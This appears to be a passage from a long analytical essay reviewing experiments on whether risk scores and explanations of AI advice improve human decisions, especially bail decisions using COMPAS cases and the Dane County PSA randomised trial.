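All five groups did better than people without a score and worse than the score's own predictions, which earned 0.80. None of the four groups given an explanation did significantly better than the group given only the score, and all four averaged slightly worse.

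The varied counterfactuals' only success was in cases where the score was wrong. People who saw them predicted those cases significantly better than people with the plain score (p < 0.05). This is what transparency is supposed to achieve, but the group's overall accuracy did not improve, so it probably lost about as much where the score was right as it gained where the score was wrong. A display that just made people trust the score less would produce the same pattern. The result is also one of many tests in the paper, so it could be luck.

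Some participants used the counterfactuals to examine the model. One noticed that the model would have given a defendant a lower score if he had had more juvenile misdemeanors, which makes little sense. Others found the counterfactuals too far-fetched to be useful, or complained that they showed how the score could have been different but did not explain the actual score.

Explanations might also help people in ways other than making their predictions more accurate. *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021), which used reoffending as one of its two tasks, judges explanations by whether they help people understand the model, notice when it is uncertain, and trust it the right amount. Ibrahim and colleagues found mixed results on trust. Only people with the varied counterfactuals rated the score's accuracy in line with how accurate it had been for them, and only people with all the feature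 weights could tell how fair it had been. However, all five groups, including the one with no explanation, relied more on the score when it was more accurate. This contradicts the 2019 result and suggests that people may not be quite as bad at judging when to rely on a score as they first seemed.

In every group that saw a score, participants lowered it more for black defendants than for white ones, the opposite of what Green and Chen had found. Some said they expected algorithms to be biased against black people and had corrected for it. The direction of the effect evidently depends on who takes part and what they have heard about such tools, so neither study is a good guide to how a judge would behave.

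An older experiment found even less effect. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared people who had no AI, an AI prediction, or a prediction with an explanation. On census data, the prediction made people more accurate, but adding an explanation did not significantly improve accuracy further (p = 0.28). On COMPAS cases, people without AI were right 63.7% of the time, and the other two groups had similar accuracy, with no significant differences among the three.

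These experiments tested explanations of individual scores, mostly from models too complicated to show in full. None gave participants a complete points table like the PSA's, so the null results here are not direct evidence about the PSA. The apartment experiments are still the closest test of an open formula.

### Explaining a score's bias

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent experiment, in which 48 people decided whether to grant or deny parole. Everyone worked under three conditions, in an order that varied from person to person: without help, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The profiles came from COMPAS records, but the researchers copied each criminal history into profiles of black and white men and women, so race and sex did not predict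 who had reoffended.

The researchers simulated the AI, making its recommendations right half the time and generating the bias figures at random. Participants therefore had no useful advice to follow and no real bias to correct. Their accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions.

The paper's main result is that people became fairer, but its measure of fairness also depends on how many decisions each person made. The measure is the average size of the gap between a participant's accuracy for black and white candidates, regardless of which group the participant judged more accurately. It fell from 26.6 points without AI to 11.1 points with the chart. Participants made only eight decisions without AI and 32 with the chart, and a gap calculated from fewer decisions is usually larger by chance. The last column below shows the average gap for a completely unbiased person who is right 60% of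 the time.

| Condition | Decisions per person | Observed gap by race | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 26.6 points | About 27 points |
| Recommendation | 16 | 16.7 points | About 19 points |
| Recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 points | About 14 points |

The decline is almost exactly what chance would produce. Daish and colleagues report that the unequal numbers had no significant effect in a simulation run before the experiment, but that is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic. The gaps between men and women follow the same pattern, although the chart was about ethnicity.

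The paper also reports that 45% of parole denials were correct without AI and 63% with the chart. Half of the candidates had reoffended, so if people were right in 60% of all decisions, more than half of their combined denials must have been correct. The 45% probably reflects how the paper averages over people who denied parole only a few times. This experiment provides very little evidence about whether such charts make decisions fairer. A better test would give every condition the same number of decisions and use a model that is actually biased.

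### Why a better prediction can lead to a worse decision

Most of these experiments asked people to predict, but a judge has to decide. A prediction is right or wrong, while a decision also depends on how much one cares about each kind of harm. Suppose that p is the chance that a defendant will offend if released, H is the harm this would do, and J is the harm of jailing him. Someone who wants to minimise expected harm should jail him only if

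p × H > J, or equivalently p > J/H.

A score is meant to improve p without changing the threshold J/H. But a large percentage could also make risk feel more important, which would lower the threshold. Suppose a judge would normally jail people above 40%, and the defendant's true risk is 30%. Without a score, the judge guesses 35% and releases him. The score corrects the judge's estimate to 30% but also makes the judge worry more about crime and jail anyone above 25%, including this defendant. That decision is worse by the judge's original values, even though the prediction is more accurate.

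Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested this with 2,140 people from Mechanical Turk. About half dealt with bail and half with government loans for home improvements. In each setting, some people saw a risk score and others didn't, and some made predictions while others made decisions. Everyone received $3, and those who made predictions could earn up to $1 more for accuracy. Green and Chen gave the two tasks to different people because asking someone to estimate risk would itself draw attention to risk. They used the average prediction for each defendant or borrower to estimate how much risk the people making decisions had perceived.

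In the bail cases, the average reward for predictions rose from 0.72 to 0.75 with the score. The relationship between perceived risk and detention also became steeper. If r is the perceived risk in units of 10%, the fitted log-odds of detention were

- without the score: −2.74 + 0.60r
- with the score: −3.88 + 0.87r

The chance of detention falls from about 28% to 22% at a perceived risk of 30%, and rises from about 70% to 79% at a perceived risk of 60%. Whether this is good depends on one's values. Simulations that isolated the change produced fewer detentions and fewer false positives, but the gap in detention rates between black and white defendants grew from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

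The loan results were clearly worse. The score greatly improved predictions, from 0.75 to 0.83, and lowered the average perceived risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3%. The rejection rate hardly changed, going from 22.1% to 23.1%, although one would expect lower perceived risk to lead to many more approvals. At a perceived risk of 30%, people with the score rejected 18.8% of applicants, while people without it rejected 8.7%. The simulations suggest that the rejection rate would have fallen to 14.9% if the score had changed only people's predictions.

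Green and Chen conclude that the score made people more averse to risk. They may well be right, but their design allows another explanation, because it assumes that people making decisions took in the score as fully as people making predictions did. Someone who has to write down a percentage will naturally look hard at the percentage on the screen, but someone who only has to approve or reject a loan may not. If the people deciding on loans looked less closely at the score, they would still have believed that the risk was high, and their rejections would look like greater aversion to risk. Under either explanation, the score improved predictions in one group without improving decisions in the other. An experiment that measures only predictions may therefore overstate how much a score would help a court.

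### Laypeople and tidy summaries

All of these participants were laypeople with little at stake. In the first experiment, the median participant finished in 12 minutes, including the tutorial, which is less than half a minute per defendant. Real bail hearings can also be very short, but judges see the defendant and may be more attached to their own judgement. Other experiments have tested real judges, and their results are a better guide to courts.

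The case summaries also differ from real files in ways that push the results in both directions. They leave out the police reports, victim statements and courtroom impressions that can distract a judge, which probably makes people look better than they would in court. But they also leave out nearly all the information a person could have that the score doesn't include, so there is almost no U, in the terms used earlier. If people and the model have the same few facts and the model combines them better, it's no surprise that people rarely beat the score. These experiments can show that people adjust scores badly when they have nothing to add, but not how well they adjust them when they know something relevant that the score leaves out, such as that the defendant was in hospital on his court date.

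The profiles also come only from defendants whom courts released, so the people whom judges considered most dangerous are mostly missing.

Laypeople seemed to do much better in a famous 2018 study by Dressel and Farid, who asked about 400 people from Mechanical Turk whether defendants from the COMPAS data would reoffend within two years. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that 20 people judged each of 1,000 defendants, and that their majority vote was about as accurate and fair as COMPAS. Green and Chen point out that this result holds only for the pooled votes. COMPAS was more accurate than individuals, although many readers took the study to mean that an untrained person could match it. Unlike judges, participants also learned the true outcome straight after each answer. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this feedback probably explains the good results, since people did considerably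 worse in later studies without it.

Feedback seems to have helped people in the 2018 study and hurt them in the 2019 study, probably because the two studies asked for different kinds of answers. Dressel and Farid asked for a yes or a no, so participants could learn how often defendants reoffend without a penalty for extreme estimates.

Combining people's predictions with the AI's may be more useful than letting people revise their predictions after seeing the score. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyzes an earlier experiment in which 531 laypeople each predicted rearrest for 40 offenders from Pennsylvania. It takes the answers of those who made a prediction before seeing the score and combines them with the AI's independent judgments. It concludes from this and other datasets that this improves accuracy. People then don't have to decide when to trust the score, which they have mostly done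 badly. However, this would be a large change for a court, because a formula would settle disagreements that the law currently leaves to the judge.

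## Across all kinds of task, when do explanations help?

Averaged over many tasks, explanations make people only slightly better at using an AI's advice, and the most careful studies find almost no gain. Explanations seem to help more when they give people an easy way to check the answer, or when they contain something people would otherwise have missed. Explanations of risk scores rarely make the answer easy to check, because nobody can verify in advance whether a defendant will miss court.

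### The pooled experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. Many tested several displays or used several measures, which gave 370 results in total.

Some of these results were percentages and others were errors in dollars or ratings of quality. To compare them, the researchers converted each one to Hedges' g:

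g = (average of people with AI − average of the comparison) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much results vary from person to person, and the full formula also corrects slightly for small samples. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means accuracy is 2.3 points lower. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The last column below gives the range of averages that fit the data reasonably well.

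| People with AI, compared with | Experiments | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human alone | All | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of human alone and AI alone | All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of human alone and AI alone | With explanations | −0.25 | −0.43 to −0.06 |
| The better of human alone and AI alone | Without explanations | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.01 |

The AI usually helped people, but on average, people using the AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Explanations made no significant difference to this, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers spend less effort on them.

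I.e., complementary performance was absent on average, but the average hides a lot of variation. When the AI was better alone, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). When the human was better alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used equally accurate AIs for different tasks:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
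|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They think people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI on it. If so, predicting reoffending is like the hotel review task, at least for the laypeople in the earlier experiments, who did worse than the score. The results also improved over time, from an average of −0.56 in 2020 to 0.11 in the first half of 2023, though the later figure is not significantly different from zero.

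The finding about explanations is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from comparing experiments that had explanations with others that didn't, and these also differed in their tasks, participants and AIs. A better test would be to give everyone in an experiment the same advice and explain it to a randomly chosen half.

### Explained and unexplained advice

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026; XAI means explainable AI) pools comparisons between separate groups of people from 27 articles, covering only tasks where each answer is right or wrong. People with explained advice did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 better than people with unexplained advice. If results follow a bell curve, a random person with explained advice would beat a random unaided person about 64% of the time, but would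 beat a random person with unexplained advice only about 52.5% of the time.

This is compatible with the negative average in Vaccaro and colleagues because Haag never compares assisted people with the AI alone. In the hotel-review task, the combination's 69% is much better than the 55% for unaided people but still worse than the AI's 73%. Both analyses find a clear benefit when they compare assisted people with unaided people. An effect of 0.09 is too small for Vaccaro and colleagues to detect, since their averages for experiments with and without explanations each have an interval nearly 0.4 wide.

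An earlier meta-analysis reached much the same estimate. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) covered nine articles and found a gain of 0.07 over unexplained advice, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. Haag's larger sample narrowed the interval to between 0.01 and 0.16.

Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias from problems such as unclear randomisation or selective reporting. The gain from adding explanations was 0.05 in studies with low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant (p = 0.06). The comparison with unaided people showed no such pattern, so the benefit of the advice itself seems reliable. I think the 0.05 from low-risk studies is the best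 estimate of what explanations add. It amounts to half a percentage point of accuracy if the standard deviation is 10 points.

The type of explanation made no significant difference. Feature weights gained 0.11, similar past cases 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02.

### Following the AI more, whether it is right or wrong

A small average effect could mean that people ignore explanations. It could also mean that explanations change people's decisions in ways that cancel out. Suppose the AI is right in a share q of yes-or-no cases, and people follow a share R of its right answers and a share W of its wrong ones. Then

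accuracy = q × R + (1 − q) × (1 − W)

In one example, an AI is right 84% of the time. Without an explanation, people follow 95% of its right answers and catch 45% of its mistakes. With an explanation, they follow 97% of its right answers but catch only 35% of its mistakes, so their accuracy is 87% either way.

The numbers above are invented, but *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. They chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, at 84% for the reviews and 65% for the logic questions. Earlier experiments had mostly used AIs that were much more accurate than people, so anything that made people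 follow the AI would have looked helpful. Participants also earned more for accuracy, and the review tasks offered an extra bonus that they could not win by blindly agreeing with the AI.

One group worked alone and another saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The remaining groups also saw explanations. For reviews, these highlighted the words or sentences that supported the answer. For logic questions, the researchers supplied short written arguments, including a plausible one for each wrong option.

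In all three tasks, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were more accurate than either the AI or people working alone, a result called complementary performance. On beer reviews, for example, they were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for people alone. Explanations did not improve accuracy further. People who also saw an explanation of the AI's answer were right 88% of the time (p = 0.24).

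Bansal and colleagues found that explaining the AI's chosen answer tended to help when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, as the same explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes in this task without help, and the researchers suspect that seeing obvious mistakes taught participants to be careful.

They also tried an adaptive display, which showed the case for the other answer whenever the AI was unsure. It made people agree less with the AI in those cases, as intended. It did not make them significantly more accurate, since doubting the AI's answer helps only if people can find a better one.

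Recent experiments have found similar results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed right advice or rejected wrong advice more often with explanations, by 2.1 percentage points with one display and 3.8 with another. But the rate at which they overrode wrong advice did not differ significantly (37.7% with explanations, 40.0% without). *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

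### Learning from outcomes

Perhaps people need practice before they can tell a good explanation from a bad one. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers analysed by Vaccaro and colleagues and records what chances to learn each experiment offered. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included such feedback.

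In experiments that provided both explanations and feedback, people working with AI tended to outperform whichever was better alone, the human or the AI (g = 0.30). They did worse than this benchmark when they got explanations but no feedback (g = −0.31). Feedback made no clear difference in experiments without explanations. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations may help mainly when people can learn from outcomes how reliable the AI is.

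This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it is thin. The positive average rests on 24 results, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. As Berger and colleagues themselves stress, none of the experiments randomly varied feedback. The experiments by Bansal and colleagues also count as successes for explanations with feedback, although people did just as well without an explanation.

The speed-dating and bail experiments described earlier did vary feedback, and their results are less encouraging. Judges would also find it hard to learn from feedback, since outcomes are known only months later, and only for the people they release.

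### When checking is cheaper than solving

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only if it helps the person verify the model's answer. They consider it largely irrelevant whether the explanation faithfully describes the model's reasoning.

Their main example is a maze, similar to one in an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues. The AI reports whether there is a way through. Without an explanation, a person can either trust the answer or solve the whole maze. If the AI also highlights a path, the person can check in a few seconds whether it crosses a wall.

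The saving is easy to calculate. Suppose solving a maze takes a time S, checking the path takes a time C, and the check succeeds with probability q. Someone who checks first, and solves the maze only if the check fails, spends on average

C + (1 − q) × S

This is less than S whenever C < q × S. If solving takes 60 seconds, checking takes 10 and the path is good 80% of the time, the average is 22 seconds. The person also catches the AI's bad paths, so the pair can do better than either alone, even if the AI is weaker than the person. But a bad path does not prove that there is no good one, so Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree.

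A review of earlier studies sorted 29 results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five where it did, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. The tasks were mazes, quiz questions, questions answered from Wikipedia and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed no such gain. The remaining three did, but people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

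The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the experiments themselves, after the results were known. At least one of the five successes, the quiz experiment, is also doubtful. Bansal and colleagues, including both Fok and Weld, had earlier listed it among the experiments without complementary performance.

Still, the account fits the experiments on apartments and reoffending, and it counts against the idea that transparency improves decisions. A published points table shows exactly how a risk score is calculated. A judge can use it to check the arithmetic and the inputs, such as the shoplifter's missed court date, but not to verify the forecast. So on this view, transparency should help judges catch clerical errors but do little when the record is right and the prediction is wrong.

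### Answering before seeing the advice

If people accept explanations too easily, one remedy is "cognitive forcing", meaning designs that push people to think for themselves. Buçinca and colleagues argued in 2021 that it can reduce overreliance. In the most common version, people give their own answer before seeing the AI's. One reason to expect this to work is that an explanation shown too early can anchor people, as Fok and Weld note.

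Results in the bail and apartment experiments were slightly better when people answered first, but the designs that had them do so also differed from the others in other ways. If people who decide first agree with the AI less often, both R and W in the formula above would fall, whereas explanations tend to raise both. Whether accuracy rises then depends on how often the AI is right.

The meta-analyses don't establish how well it works to have people answer first. Berger and colleagues counted 114 results from designs that did this, but did not estimate how well those designs worked. Answering first also takes longer, since people must solve every case themselves when a quick check might have been enough. This matters less for a judge, who has to form a view of the defendant anyway.

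### Useless explanations and unused ones

When an explanation fails to improve decisions, it may have contained nothing useful, or people may have failed to use what it contained. The first problem calls for a better explanation, and the second for training or a better display. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes distinguishing the two problems by comparing people with an ideal reasoner.

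The ideal reasoner knows how often each outcome follows each piece of information, and always takes the action with the best expected result. If V is the information it receives, a the action, s the true state and u(a, s) the value of taking that action in that state, its average score is

R(V) = average over V of [ the highest expected u(a, s), given V ]

Nobody with the same information can do better on average. The method then has five steps:

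1. Define the decision, including the possible actions, the possible states and the value of each combination.
2. Calculate the ideal score with no information about the case beyond the base rate. In a group where 30% of defendants reoffend, someone who always predicts "no" is right 70% of the time.
3. Calculate the ideal score with all the facts of the case. If it is barely higher, no explanation can help much.
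4. Record what people decide without the explanation. Calculate the ideal score for a reasoner who knows only those decisions, then for one who also has the explanation. The increase is the useful information that the explanation adds to what people already use.
5. Run a randomised experiment to see how much the explanation actually improves people's decisions.

In this invented example, people are right 71% of the time with or without either explanation.

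| What the ideal reasoner knows | Score with explanation A | Score with explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the base rate | 70% | 70% |
| People's decisions | 72% | 72% |
| People's decisions and the explanation | 72% | 78% |
| All the facts of the case | 80% | 80% |

An ordinary experiment would find that neither explanation helped. The benchmark shows that A added no useful information, while B contained useful information that people did not use.

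Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation can't improve the decisions of an ideal reasoner who already has the facts of the case and the prediction. The explanation is calculated from these, so it adds no information about the outcome. Explanations can therefore help only because people are not ideal reasoners. They may overlook a fact, misjudge its importance or lack the time to think it through. For example, judges can learn from the PSA's points because no judge knows exactly how each of its nine inputs relates to rearrest.

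Guo and colleagues applied their method to data from two earlier studies. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, explanations changed accuracy on review tasks by between −2 and 1 percentage points. The explanations themselves seem to have been the problem, because they added almost nothing to what people already got from reading the review. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this failure. The one partial exception was highlighting the words behind the AI's chosen answer in book reviews, which is also where Bansal and colleagues had seen explanations help people when the AI was wrong.

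In the other study, Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. People were bad at this without explanations, so they had much more room to improve.

| Explanation | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights on the words that mattered to the model | 10 points | 7 to 13 |
| Two similar reviews | 8 points | 4 to 11 |
| Highlights on random words | 7 points | 3 to 10 |

Explanations clearly improved decisions here, and the benchmark confirms that the real highlights and the similar reviews contained information people had been missing. But random highlights, which contain no information about whether a review is fake, achieved most of the same gain. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully, or makes the AI look more convincing. Making the AI more convincing would be enough to raise accuracy, since according to Bansal and colleagues the AI in this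 task was right 87% of the time and people alone only 51%. So even when an explanation contains useful information and accuracy rises, that doesn't prove the information caused the gain.

Guo and colleagues reject the claim that explanations must allow verification to help. An explanation can also help indirectly, for example by showing that the model is unreliable for a certain kind of case, so that people rely more on their own knowledge. The notice about unusual apartments seems to have worked this way. I think Guo and colleagues are right that verification is not strictly necessary, though it remains the condition supported by the most successes. Hullman's group, the Epistemic Decisions Lab (2026), has also used the benchmark to design explanations, by adapting SHAP to highlight the information that people are missing.

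The benchmark has practical limits. For text and images, the researchers must first group similar cases, and the ideal score depends on how they do it. The benchmark also requires the true outcome of every case, which courts lack for people they keep in jail. But it suggests a way to test whether judges use information that isn't in the database. If an ideal reasoner predicts better from the recorded facts plus the judge's decision than from the recorded facts alone, the decision must reflect some of that missing information.

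## What happened when a court gave judges a risk score in a random half of cases?

Giving court officials the PSA moved their decisions modestly towards its recommendations. It had no detectable effect on the accuracy of those decisions, or on crime, missed court dates or time in jail. The evidence comes from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where officials saw the score in a random half of cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, call it the first real-world randomised trial of how an algorithmic risk score affects judges. (Much older experiments in Manhattan and Philadelphia tested guidelines for setting bail.)

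Unlike the online experiments, the trial involved trained officials, real defendants and facts that the score leaves out.

### How the trial worked

Dane County has about 540,000 people and includes Madison, the state capital. People still in jail after an arrest normally have a first hearing within about two days. A court commissioner (called a "judge" in most papers on the trial) chooses between a signature bond and cash bail, and may add conditions such as drug tests. This choice does not determine whether the person goes home, because some people pay the bail and leave, while others get a signature bond but stay in jail because, for example, immigration authorities have asked the jail to hold them.

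A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. County staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the printout to the commissioner and the lawyers only if the case number was even. Prosecutors didn't know which number would come next, so they could not steer a case into a particular group. This is about as good as assigning cases by coin flip, and Imai and colleagues report that the two groups had similar backgrounds.

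Commissioners had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest whether or not they received the printout. Defence lawyers sometimes described the person's job, family and time in the area, and prosecutors sometimes added details about the arrest or the criminal record. Commissioners therefore had a lot of the information that no score includes.

The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School designed the trial with the county. Arnold Ventures, which had paid for the PSA's development, funded part of the research. This funding is not much of a concern because the results are mostly unfavourable to the tool.

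Most analyses use only each person's first arrest during the trial. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (Jiang, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) explains why including later arrests is a problem. The score may change who gets bail, and therefore who is free to be arrested again. If so, the people who return for a second hearing may differ between the two groups, and simply comparing them is no longer fair.

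### The mistakes nobody can see

When a commissioner sets cash bail, researchers can't know whether the person would have committed a new crime on a signature bond, because they can check that only for people the commissioner granted one. This is the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes researchers can observe.

One way around it is to assume that people who got cash bail would have behaved like similar people who got a signature bond. But the commissioner may have set bail because of something in the police report or the hearing that isn't in the researchers' data, so two people who look identical in the data could carry very different risks.

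Randomisation is a better solution. In each half of the trial, every defendant falls into one of four boxes of a table. The columns show what the defendant would do if given a signature bond, whatever the commissioner decided.

| | Would stay out of trouble | Would commit a new crime |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | A: correct, visible | B: false negative, visible |
| Cash bail | C: false positive, hidden | D: correct, hidden |

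Let each letter stand for a share of all cases. Then A + C is the share of people who would stay out of trouble with a signature bond. The commissioner's decision moves people between A and C but does not change their total. Because the county assigned cases at random, the total is the same in both halves, apart from chance. Writing 1 for the half with the score and 0 for the half without it:

A₁ + C₁ = A₀ + C₀

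C₁ − C₀ = A₀ − A₁

Nobody can see C in either half, but the difference depends only on A, which is visible. If commissioners with the score give signature bonds to two more harmless people in every hundred, they must be setting unnecessary bail for two fewer. Ben-Michael and colleagues use this result to compare the total error, B + C, between the two halves. (One line of their journal article prints the equation with a sign reversed, but the theorem that follows is correct.)

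The counts in an early version of the trial data show how it works. The last column is in percentage points.

| | Without the score | With the score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 943 | 948 | – |
| A: signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) | +0.7 |
| B: signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) | −1.1 |
| C: unnecessary cash bail | Hidden | Hidden | −0.7 |
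| B + C: all errors | Hidden | Hidden | −1.7 |

The score therefore reduced errors by about 1.7 points in these data, which is well within what chance would produce.

The algebra also assumes that the printout affects a person's later behaviour only through the choice between signature bond and cash bail. This assumption could fail if knowing about the score changes how defendants behave, though that seems unlikely. At least one defendant did know about it, since the official at a hearing described by PBS Wisconsin called the case close and said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". A more serious worry is that the printout may also have changed the conditions of release, such as monitoring, which these analyses don't account for.

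### What changed in the first 1,891 cases

Because staff had calculated the PSA for every case, researchers can also compare decisions with recommendations that the commissioner never saw.

| Recommendation and decision | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Recommendation cash bail, decision signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
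| Recommendation signature bond, decision cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Commissioners decided differently from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when they had not seen it and in 24.5% when they had. The score raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the effect is probably real. Overall use of cash bail was about 25% in both halves, so the score seems to have changed who got bail more than how many people did.

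Ben-Michael and colleagues found that giving judges the score had no significant effect on total errors, false positives or false negatives, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new crime or a new violent crime. They describe the estimates as relatively precise, but I think the results are less certain than that suggests. A rough calculation from the counts above gives a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points for the change in total errors, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from 9 points fewer errors to 5.5 points more.

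Suppose the score changed decisions in 5.6% of cases, always towards the recommendation. If every change had corrected a mistake, the error rate would have fallen by 5.6 percentage points. That is only about 1.5 standard errors, too few to be statistically significant. So the interim data could easily have shown no significant improvement even if every change was correct, and one would expect a mixture of good and bad changes. The data do rule out a dramatic improvement, but the modest shift in decisions had already ruled that out.

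Ben-Michael and colleagues warn that these results illustrate their method and are not the trial's final findings. The data cover about 40% of enrolled cases. In a 2020 interim report on the first year, Greiner and colleagues also said it was too early for conclusions. The one strong effect they found was that the types and amounts of bail varied less when commissioners had the printout. More uniform decisions may be fairer but are not necessarily more accurate.

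Imai and colleagues saw hints that the score made commissioners more lenient with women and stricter with high-risk men. Only about a fifth of the defendants were women, so the pattern could easily be due to chance.

### Would the score have done better alone?

The county never let the score decide alone, so the trial can't directly measure how well the score would have done, but it can put limits on the answer. When the commissioner and the recommendation agree, letting the score decide would change nothing, so any difference in performance comes from the cases where they disagree.

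In the half of cases decided without the score, there were 195 in which the recommendation was cash bail but the commissioner chose a signature bond, so we know what these people went on to do. If 65% of them stayed out of trouble, following the score alone would have imposed unnecessary bail on about 127 people, or 13% of all cases. In another 89 cases, or 9%, the recommendation was a signature bond but the commissioner set cash bail. We don't know how many of these people would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, so following the score could have spared anywhere from none to all 89 of them unnecessary bail. The rate of false positives, meaning unnecessary bail, would therefore have been between 4 and 13 percentage points higher under the score alone than under the commissioner's decisions.

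The 65% figure is invented, but the full analysis uses the same logic and combines both halves of the trial to narrow the range. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the score alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the commissioners' decisions did, especially for non-white defendants. The difference in false negatives was generally not significant.

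This result partly reflects where the county set its cutoffs. The framework recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while commissioners imposed it in about 25%, so we would expect the framework to produce more false positives. The county could have raised the cutoffs without changing the score. The trial therefore gives a reason not to follow Dane County's recommendations automatically, but it does not show that commissioners rank people by risk better than the PSA does.

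Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama 3, a language model. They told it to act as a Dane County judge and to weigh unnecessary incarceration against the risks of missed court dates, new crimes and violent crimes. They gave it the PSA's inputs and asked it to choose release or cash bail and give a reason. It too would have imposed much more unnecessary bail than the commissioners. But it had no police report or lawyers' arguments, and the researchers tried only one prompt. Llama 3 is also an old model now, so the result is weak evidence about how current models would do.

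### What the cost ratio of 1.78 means

To weigh the two kinds of error against each other, Ben-Michael and colleagues let ℓ be the cost of one unnecessary cash bail, measured against a cost of 1 for a signature bond followed by a new crime. The total cost of a way of deciding is then

cost = share of false negatives + ℓ × share of false positives

They tried values of ℓ from 0.01 to 100. The commissioners were significantly better than the score alone when ℓ was 1.78 or more. The results were inconclusive below 1.78 and did not favour the score at any value.

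The paper concludes that human decisions are preferable when the two errors are about equally bad or false positives are worse. This seems too generous to the commissioners, since a threshold of 1.78 means a false positive must be nearly twice as bad as a false negative. Many people would consider a new crime worse than an unnecessary demand for a few hundred dollars, and for them the comparison is inconclusive. The longer version of the paper puts the threshold at 1.63 for missed court dates but only 0.35 for violent crimes. The low figure makes sense, because only about 5% of defendants were arrested for a new violent crime, and most people required to post bail would not have committed one even without it.

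The researchers also looked for the best rule for when to show commissioners the score. The rule they found would show it only for defendants with the violence flag and fairly high scores on the other two scales. Even this rule would have reduced errors by only about one percentage point compared with never showing the score.

### The final results

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final report, which followed cases from the whole trial for two years. The score again moved decisions towards the recommendations. The table shows the effect on people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime.

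| Decision | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
| Higher cash bail | 23% | 25% |

A 13-point fall in signature bonds is a fairly large change for the people in this group. But across all cases, 28% of defendants committed a new crime when the commissioner had the score and 27% when the commissioner did not, not a significant difference. The score also did not significantly change violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended, or measures of racial fairness.

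The county started printing the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody on January 3, 2020, according to the county memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019). It did so without waiting for these results, and the final summary came out four years later.

### Why crime did not change

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call best guesses. The first is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County. Among people who spent at least one day out of jail, those with high scores for failure to appear missed court only slightly more often than those with low scores. The same was true for new crimes and violent crimes.

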